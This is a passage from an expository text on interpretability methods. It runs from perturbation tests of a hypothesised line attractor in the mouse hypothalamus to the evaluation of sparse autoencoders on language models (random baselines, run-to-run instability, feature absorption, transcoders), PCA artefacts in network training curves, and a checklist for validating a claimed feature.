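The clearest use of stimulation to test a component from a fitted model comes from the mouse hypothalamus. Researchers had fitted dynamical models to recordings from male mice during aggressive encounters, and the fits suggested an approximate line attractor, a line of persistent states. They proposed that a mouse's position along this line might encode how intense and lasting its aggressive state is. But a fitted model can have a line attractor when the circuit has none, as happened with the chain of unrecorded neurons.

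Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested the model by stimulating selected neurons. A line attractor makes two predictions. Along the line, the strength follows

x(t + 1) = x(t) + input

so three separate pulses of size 1 should leave the activity at 1, then 2, then 3. In other directions, activity should decay. If it halves at every step, a pulse of size 1 will fall to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon vanish.

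Both predictions held, at least approximately. Pulses along the line added up and the activity persisted, while Vinograd and colleagues found that activity briefly pushed off the line quickly returned to it. The false attractor in the chain would have failed this test, so the experiment removes the main reason to suspect that this attractor came from fitting a model to a partial recording.

Two further results count against the possibility that persistent activity comes from a slow process inside each cell alone. Stimulating single cells showed that the neurons contributing to the attractor influence one another selectively. Mice with stronger connections of this kind also had more stable attractors, though this is only a correlation between animals. The network models that best reproduced the findings combined dense connections with slow chemical transmission. Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden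 Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* describes a companion study in which the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin contributed to the signal, which is consistent with a role for slow transmission.

The evidence that the line attractor exists is stronger than the evidence that it encodes an emotion. Activity that adds up and persists demonstrates the attractor, but to show that it sets the level of aggression, experimenters would need to move the activity to different points on the line and find matching changes in the mouse's behavior. The group's later review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), says only that such attractors may encode the intensity and duration of internal states.

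A comparable case in the fruit fly has a clearer link to behaviour. Rajpal and Goodman recount that when researchers used light to perturb a ring of neurons that tracks the fly's heading, the fly's orientation changed.

### The limits of stimulation

Stimulation can push a circuit into states that it never reaches on its own. In the three-neuron example, a light that drives all three neurons equally keeps the activity on its natural plane, but one that drives only neuron 2 moves it off the plane. The circuit may respond strongly and repeatably to this push even if the response is irrelevant to normal behaviour. The risk is high with ordinary stimulation, because a current or a flash activates whichever suitable cells are nearby, often all at once. Choosing cells by their activity, as Vinograd and colleagues did, reduces the risk.

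Fitted models can help to choose which cells to perturb. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) judged models of cortex by whether they predicted both ordinary recordings and the effects of optogenetic inactivation. The study then used a fitted network to calculate which few dozen neurons, if perturbed, would most affect a simulated mouse's movement. This second step has so far been done only in simulation, but it suggests how an experimenter could test a model by perturbing a few chosen neurons instead of silencing a whole area.

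A perturbation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Other neurons may compensate, or the task may not need the disturbed ones. The 1,565 transistors that the games could start without may well matter to some other program.

Finally, an effect on behaviour does not prove that a component is the unit the brain uses. Suppose that an experimenter pushes the three neurons along (1, 0, −1) and the animal turns left. The same push can be written as

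(1, 0, −1) = ½(2, 1, 0) − ½(0, 1, 2)

Depending on the description, the experimenter raised a single component, or raised one and lowered another. The turn is no evidence for either description.

How activity decays after a perturbation can be more informative than whether behaviour changes. If activity persists along one direction and decays along the rest, as it did in the hypothalamus, the circuit's dynamics distinguish that direction from the others. An analyst can then choose an axis based on how the circuit behaves rather than on a method's requirement that components be perpendicular, independent or sparse. This requires perturbing activity in several directions and recording how each perturbation decays, so a single stimulation that changes behaviour is not enough.

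## Feature dictionaries in language models

Researchers who study a language model can record every unit on any text and change any of them. But single units respond to mixtures of things, as physiologists found with neurons in prefrontal cortex. Many researchers try to separate these mixtures with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which applies sparse coding, the method Olshausen and Field used on photographs, to the model's internal activity. SAEs return thousands of patterns that people can interpret. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether these are the patterns the model uses.

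### More features than units

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers per token. Researchers first hoped that each unit would stand for one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that this failed because of polysemanticity, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated concepts.

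The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores each concept as a direction across many units and fits in more concepts than it has units by letting the directions overlap. For example, a network with two units could use the three patterns from the two-pixel example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), to represent legal citations, French text and percent signs respectively. Unit 1 would then be active for both citations and percent signs, although the two are unrelated.

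This works only if few concepts are present at once. A French passage with a legal citation would give (1, 1), and so would a percent sign of strength 1.41. Such clashes may be rare, because most concepts are absent from most sentences. They also matter less in larger networks, where random directions are closer to perpendicular. Two random directions across 2,304 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Superposition is still a hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that it holds in some settings and fails in others.

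### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE takes the activations h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It gives each dictionary entry a strength in the list z, and the function σ sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each column is one feature. In the equation X = AS + E, W_dec corresponds to A and z to a column of S. Training minimises

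L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

As in sparse coding, an SAE's loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. But the encoder estimates the feature strengths in one step instead of searching for the best ones. This is fast enough for billions of tokens, though it can miss the best strengths.

The penalty also makes every strength too small. If a feature's true strength is 3 and λ is 1, the loss is lowest at z = 2.5. Newer designs limit the number of active features instead. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

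### Readable features and working edits

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand. Researchers show a language model the passages that activate a feature and ask it for a short description. They then score the description by how well a model given only that description can predict where the feature is active. Describing a feature from only the passages that activate it most strongly could inflate its score, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recomputed its scores on randomly chosen passages and concluded that the selection did not explain the high scores.

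Even critics of SAEs credit them with real discoveries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note that early work on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and that later teams scaled the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Leask and colleagues, one large dictionary had features for individual chemical elements.

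SAE features also support causal edits. In a test called RAVEL, researchers encode the token "Paris" with an SAE, replace some of its feature strengths with those of "Tokyo", and put the decoded result back into the model. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others. Trained SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.72. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve the other facts but fail to change the target. The SAE edits therefore often worked but were far from perfect.

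### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from a known dictionary of 3,200 features, which pointed in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. On average, 20 features were active at a time. They gave every SAE 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true values, which nobody knows for a real model. Then they measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned one.

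When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses a hierarchical dictionary) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a learned counterpart with a similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they learn.

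In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were almost all common ones. Much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered comes from the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, because the most common 9 per cent of features produce nearly 60 per cent of the variance. An SAE can therefore rebuild the activations well while missing almost every rare concept, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour.

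The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions they had partly prevented from learning. In the frozen-decoder version, the features are random directions that never change, and training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each feature is used. In the frozen-encoder version, random directions determine which inputs activate each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen version lets the decoder's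 features move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They reported that these baselines scored close to trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing picks the feature whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that feature detects the concept in new texts. Guessing would score 0.5 on interpretability and sparse probing.

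No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features per token.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
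| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

It is too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. The headline probing result comes from the frozen decoder, which edits only slightly better than no edit. The headline editing result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is well behind the trained SAE when the probe can use five features. Across three experimental setups (two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B), trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs each.

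Interpretability and probing scores also depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30 per cent of BatchTopK's features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The interpretability score therefore falls when the activation patterns are random, but it provides little evidence about whether the decoder's directions are right.

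### How much the soft-frozen version learns

A soft-frozen SAE dictionary almost certainly cannot contain a given true feature, even if the dictionary is not really random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 starting directions lying within a similarity of 0.8 of that feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵.

The calculation is correct, but it rules out only close matches. If r is the random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the decoder can learn

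d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with the true feature, about 30 times the typical similarity between random directions. Tightening the constraint reduces how much a feature can learn, and Korznikov and colleagues tried two stricter limits. Their results can be set beside a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

| Minimum similarity to random start | Highest possible similarity to f | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
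|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing stay fairly stable between 0.80 and 0.95. But the largest change comes from giving a frozen decoder a little freedom, which raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68, more than halfway to the trained score. The objection therefore holds for editing, which seems to require learned directions, but not for single-feature probing, where the added freedom makes no clear difference. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

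Neither the trained SAEs nor the baselines edited well in a later layer of Gemma or in Llama 3 8B. Even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and one Llama baseline scored 0.485 despite explaining none of the variance. The similar scores in those layers are therefore no evidence that random features are as good as learned ones.

Korznikov and colleagues fairly describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. They propose that developers of new designs train the three baselines alongside them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes SAEs with random or shuffled weights and adds a perfect "oracle" that contains the true features of artificial data and returns their exact strengths. If a measure does not rank the oracle well above the damaged SAEs, researchers cannot use it to establish that a feature is real.

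### SAEs on untrained models

Another baseline comes from randomising the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE.

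The interpretability scores for random and trained weights overlapped in the largest model, but the trained weights scored higher in the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random code each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The SAEs were therefore responding to something in the text that random weights preserved.

A short derivation shows how that can happen. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

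Wx = (WD)z

The strengths z stay the same and only the directions change, so a random layer can pass on the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE can find it. Heap and colleagues saw signs of this in the features. Those from random models were mostly active on one token or a few. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

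An SAE that finds tokens in a random network is correct, because the tokens are there. The results count against using the average interpretability score as evidence of learned computation, and Heap and colleagues claim no more than that. They also cite a study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. Tests like that one, which look for specific structure that only a trained model should have, are more informative than the average score.

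### Different runs, different features

If an SAE found the features that a model uses, retraining it from another random start should return the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

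Only 42 per cent of features were shared between runs in Pythia 160M, with a dictionary of about 33,000 features, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of one run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to groups of characters inside longer words.

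Earlier reports had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training runs robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier SAEs had smaller dictionaries and used the penalty on total activity. In their own tests, that penalty also gave more stable features than TopK. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. TopK was the best design at recovering known features, so a more stable design is not necessarily more accurate.

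In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 to examine which features change from run to run. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features returned either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their less frequent activation.

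The unstable features also lay in similar regions of the activation space from run to run. A classifier trained to recognise them by their directions in one SAE did almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs produce different axes within a shared subspace, like the two descriptions of the three-neuron recording. Their comparison of the subspaces is weaker evidence on its own, because the unstable features span around 60 per cent of the available dimensions and any two subspaces that large would overlap a great deal.

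These results make stability a useful filter for features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and built dictionaries that reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. But recurrence cannot show that a feature is correct, because a method can make the same mistake on every run. Independent component analysis can do this, and sparse autoencoders also make a systematic error.

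### Absorption

The mistake follows from the sparsity penalty. Take two perpendicular features of length 1, "starts with S" and "the word short". The second never occurs without the first, so the token "short" activates both. An SAE with one entry for each needs two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2. But it could instead replace the "short" entry with a single direction that combines both features:

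("starts with S" + "short") / √2

A single strength of 1.41 now rebuilds the token exactly, so the "starts with S" entry can stay at zero. Using one strength instead of two was desirable for the two-pixel image (3, 3), but here it leaves the dictionary with an entry that appears to mean "starts with S" but is zero for this token, an exception readers would be unlikely to guess.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced what they call feature absorption using four artificial features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered all four perfectly when they were active independently. When one feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

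Chanin and colleagues then found feature absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", while a feature for the word "short" was strongly active. The "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general feature would normally be, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the feature that remained after taking out the S direction. This is strong evidence that the model still used the first letter, and that the SAE had moved this information to a feature with a different label.

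Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The main danger for someone monitoring a model is overlooking cases where a feature should activate but doesn't. For example, a feature that seems to track deception could miss particular kinds of deception, and examining the passages where it is active would not reveal the gap.

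### Splitting and the choice of size

Dictionary size changes the features too. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied had separate features for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a lower-case l. Such splitting is often harmless, since both features are easy to recognise. Leask and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether any size of dictionary gives a complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

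Researchers first added features from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which meant they carried information the smaller SAEs lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated what the smaller SAEs already represented. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete.

The large SAEs had a different fault, which was that they could merge separate properties into one feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and activate only "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that colour and shape are separate. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the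 first. The second SAE broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

An SAE will return a sparse decomposition of any set of directions, so this decomposition is only suggestive evidence that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The parts also resembled features in smaller SAEs, which is stronger evidence. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE size that suits the task, a choice similar to setting the number of components in an fMRI study.

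### Transcoders and altered models

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the next step transforms them. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input:

h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out, where z = σ(W_in h_in + b_in)

A transcoder's features stand in for a layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Researchers can use these transcoders to draw a graph of which features influence which others as the model produces an answer.

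Barez and colleagues urge caution about how faithful these graphs are. A model rebuilt from cross-layer transcoders can match the original exactly on a given prompt, but only because researchers copy the original's attention patterns (which determine how tokens exchange information) and correct every remaining error. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. When reconstructions fully replaced the activations in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of prompts. Training the transcoders also takes a lot of computation, about 3,800 hours on high-end processors for a full Gemma 2 9B set. Few studies have used the method so far.

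Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that inserting an ordinary SAE's reconstructions into a language model also makes its predictions significantly worse. They therefore adjust the language model to suit a trained SAE. Barez and colleagues describe later work that also pushes the dictionary's features towards right angles with one another, which makes it easier to guarantee a unique decomposition. The features then describe an altered model, so an auditor would still need evidence that they apply to the original.

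### The practical record

Simpler tools have often done better than SAEs when the researcher knows what to look for. One such tool is the linear probe, a classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. In tests by Chanin and colleagues, no SAE feature detected first letters as well as a linear probe. Barez and colleagues report that probes also beat SAEs on a broader benchmark of concept detection, and that methods trained on labels often steer a model's behaviour better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority. The dispute over steering continues. *Methodological disaster zone*, a humorous page on a Stanford website, points to a paper with the claim in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

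A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled, so Barez and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring a model with no particular concept in mind. They advise researchers to present the features as one workable approximation among several. Other unsupervised methods may work equally well. They cite a 2026 study in which independent component analysis performed about as well as SAEs, and small-scale tests in which a relative of non-negative matrix factorisation was competitive. As with the filters that resemble cells in visual cortex, success on these tests does not favour the SAE's assumptions over those of other methods.

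A more radical approach is to train models to be easier to interpret in the first place. In weight-sparse transformers, training forces most connection weights to be exactly zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others. In experiments described in the survey, small groups of the remaining connections were both necessary and sufficient for particular abilities. These models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size and take much more computing power to train, and researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections.

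## Which checks carry over to artificial networks

Researchers applied PCA to artificial networks long before large language models existed. Barez and colleagues mention a 1991 study in which Elman used it to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. PCA plots of a network's training or of its layers are now common, and they can contain the phantom waves that PCA produces from smooth data.

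### Curves in training runs and layers

ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, has about 25 million weights. Each training step changes them slightly, so a training run is a path through a space with 25 million axes. To draw the path, researchers save the weights at many steps, run PCA on them and plot the first two components. Early users of these plots noted that the two components contained most of the variance. This does not by itself show that training stays close to a plane, because the first two components of a long random walk also contain most of its variance, 76 per cent.

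Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the training paths of two models. One was a version of ResNet-50, trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other was a much simpler linear classifier, trained for 10,000 steps on small images. The ResNet path traced almost the same curves as a random walk, and its components had similar shares of the variance, except that the first component's share was larger. The linear classifier's path was more direct at first and later resembled a random walk with a pull towards a fixed point.

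ResNet's training was not a random walk, since the network ended up classifying 71 per cent of new photographs correctly. The curves look much the same whether or not a network is learning, so they are not evidence about how it learns. The larger first component, however, suggests that ResNet's parameters kept moving in a consistent direction over long stretches of training. If a random walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component picks out the drift and the others look like those of an ordinary random walk.

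The layers of a language model can produce the same curves. In a transformer, the usual design for these models, each layer l adds an update u to a running total h:

h(l + 1) = h(l) + u(l)

If the updates have similar sizes and point in unrelated directions, the path from layer to layer is a random walk. The first component then changes steadily with depth, while the second reaches an extreme in the middle layers and returns. These curves can therefore appear without one process that builds up through the network and another that is active only in the middle layers. A simple control is to add up the same updates in a shuffled order. If the curves look the same, they are not evidence of what happens at each depth.

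A turning point in a component's curve needs similar caution. In a random walk, the second component turns halfway through whatever stretch of training is analyzed, so the turn moves if the researcher picks a shorter one, just as phantom waves change with the recording window. A real event in the network would stay at the same training step.

The timing of a turning point can still be informative. If the weights change quickly at first and slowly later, the turn comes early, roughly where the path has covered half its length. A turn away from the midpoint of training therefore suggests that the pace of change varied. It may coincide with a stage of training such as the start of overfitting, when a network begins to memorise its training examples. To confirm this, researchers need a measurement that doesn't depend on PCA, such as the error on new examples.

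### Brains and networks as objects of study

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed the advantages of studying artificial networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Many of these advantages remove sources of error that affect brain recordings.

| Problem in brain recordings | Situation in an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Electrodes miss most of the cells in a circuit | Researchers can read every unit |
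| Pooling cells from different days can create extra components | Researchers can read all the units in the same run |
| Responses vary between trials, so analysts average them | The recording adds no noise, and researchers can repeat it exactly |
| Experiments allow few stimuli | Researchers can record responses to millions of inputs |
| The strengths of most connections are unknown | The weights are available |
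| Stimulation often affects neighbouring cells | Researchers can set any unit to any value |
| Other laboratories cannot study the same cells | Anyone with a copy of the network can repeat the analysis |

These advantages have limits. Outsiders cannot read the weights of most leading commercial models, and few laboratories can afford to retrain a large one. An analyst who fits an SAE to a single layer ignores the others, which brings back the problem of partial observation.

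Complete access does not make a decomposition unique either, because other axes can fit the activations equally well however many inputs the researcher records. Persuasive pictures also remain a problem. In feature visualisation, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to make a chosen unit more active. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such images can be compelling yet have little connection to the network's computation. Olah sees an advantage in the method, since anything in the final image is there because it raised the unit's activity.

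Brains may be easier to interpret than artificial networks in one respect. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that simple biological limits can make single neurons meaningful. Their examples include the energy that firing uses and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative.

Suppose two neurons represent two independent signals, u and v, that vary evenly between 0 and 1. If each neuron carries one signal, their average rates add up to 1. If they instead carry the mixtures (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, the second mixture is sometimes negative, so that neuron needs a constant 0.71 added to keep its rate from falling below zero. The average rates then add up to 1.41. Pressure to save energy would therefore favour one signal per neuron. Values in a transformer's residual stream can be negative, so there is less reason to expect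 its individual units to have separate meanings.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on the middle layer of a language model and finds a feature that is active in negative film reviews. Six steps would help the researcher judge whether the feature is real.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | No result could count against it |
| 2. Compare with surrogate data or an untrained network | The control yields an equally good feature |
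| 3. Repeat with new seeds and settings | The feature disappears or changes its meaning |
| 4. Plant known features | The method misses them |
| 5. Intervene | Nothing changes, or unrelated behaviour changes too |
| 6. Try new inputs | The feature works only on the kind of text used to find it |

For the first step, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use three levels of claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim would be that the feature's activity predicts whether a review is negative. An interventional claim would be that raising the feature makes the model more likely to call a review negative. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for example that the model would have called this particular review positive without the feature. Evidence for one level is not enough for the next. "This is the model's sentiment feature" is too vague to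 test because it could mean any of the three. It also implies that there is only one such feature.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which may be conventional in the field. The study is therefore evidence of loose wording, but it does not measure how many findings are wrong.

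### Comparing with an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, an early language model, whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. Some principal components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment to some extent.

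The correlations and the probe's success need different explanations. If a researcher tests 10 components in each of 12 layers, about 6 of the 120 tests will reach p < 0.05 even if no component carries any information. Standard corrections for multiple tests deal with this. The probe's success may have a cause other than chance, because random weights still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "dreadful" is a good clue to the sentence's sentiment.

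To support a claim about what a network has learned, a researcher therefore needs to compare the network with an untrained copy as well as with chance. The same paper reports that, for probes, the comparison with an untrained copy removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects.

In the film-review example, the researcher chose the best of perhaps 16,000 features, so each control feature has to be chosen the same way, by training an SAE on an untrained copy of the model and selecting its best feature. Suppose the original feature classifies 85 per cent of reviews correctly, while the best features from 20 untrained copies score between 66 and 74 per cent. The original beats all 20, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If the controls had also reached 85 per cent, the feature would still detect negative reviews, but its accuracy would not be evidence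 that the model had learned anything about them.

According to the paper, many controls require at most one extra run of the network. This is true for probes, but training 20 more SAEs takes considerably more compute.

Other controls answer different questions. Randomising only the layer under study tests whether its own weights matter or the information came from earlier layers. Shuffling the labels shows how good a feature the search finds when there is nothing to find. Rotating the activations at random is useful for claims about single units, because if arbitrary axes do as well as the units, the units are not special. It is much less useful for SAEs. For any rotation R,

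‖Rh − Rĥ‖ = ‖h − ĥ‖

so an SAE can rotate its whole dictionary and reach exactly the same loss.

### New seeds and planted features

The researcher should next retrain the SAE from several random starts and with different dictionary sizes. Suppose the review feature reappears in only two of ten runs, but the other eight contain several features that together span the same directions. The evidence would then support a subspace related to negative reviews, but not that specific axis within it.

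Analysis choices matter as much as the random start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when groups of neuroscientists analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question, they got different results. In artificial networks, activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another, and its results can depend on how the researcher alters the input and measures the effect.

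If the budget allows, researchers can also retrain the language model itself. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. In such a case, a claim about the algorithm would still hold after retraining, but one about a particular component would not.

The fourth step tests whether the method could have found the feature. The researcher picks an arbitrary direction and adds it to the model's activations under some chosen condition, such as when a text mentions a date, with the same frequency and strength as the review feature. If a new SAE fails to recover the planted direction, the original search was unreliable for features of that kind. Absorption can hide a general feature, so it is also worth planting one together with a specific feature that occurs only when the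 general one does.

This test should use real activations, because a simulation can leave out the detail that makes a method give the wrong answer, as happened in the comparison of stepping and ramping.

Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists should test their tools on artificial networks, because there is little evidence that the tools are good at finding what they are meant to find.

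### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

In the fifth step, d is the feature's direction, with length 1, and z is the feature's strength on a given token. The researcher can remove the feature by replacing the activations h with h − zd, or add it by replacing them with h + αd, where α sets how much is added.

A feature is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. It is specific if changing it does not affect other behaviour. The review feature would be barely necessary but largely sufficient if removing it lowered the share of negative reviews the model recognises only from 90 to 86 per cent, while adding it made the model call 70 per cent of positive reviews negative.

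This can happen when the model has a second route to the same answer. If features a and b both contribute to the verdict "negative", the results depend on how the model combines them:

| How the model combines them | Remove a | Remove both | Add a alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | No change | Verdict lost | Verdict appears |
| Both features are needed | Verdict lost | Verdict lost | No change |

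If removing a feature has no effect, that does not prove the model ignores it, because other parts of the model may compensate. Hu and colleagues describe an example in mice waiting to make a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the delay ended, which suggested that each side could restore the other. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

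Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for edits to a network's activations, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same text with the feature removed and all the earlier activations unchanged, which is impossible in an animal. Choosing what to replace the feature with is harder, because setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value in another text can give different results.

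Two kinds of control test whether the effect is specific to the review feature. The first is to add the feature to a positive review and ask the model who directed the film. If it now gets the director wrong, adding the feature may have disrupted the model generally. The second is to add other features at the same strength. If they also make the model answer "negative", the effect is not specific. The added amount should keep the feature within its normal range, because a network, like an animal's brain, can respond strongly to activity that never occurs naturally.

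*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses "specificity" differently, to mean how well the passages that activate a feature match its description. A language model scored this match on roughly 1,000 activations. A feature could score perfectly and still have no effect on the model's output.

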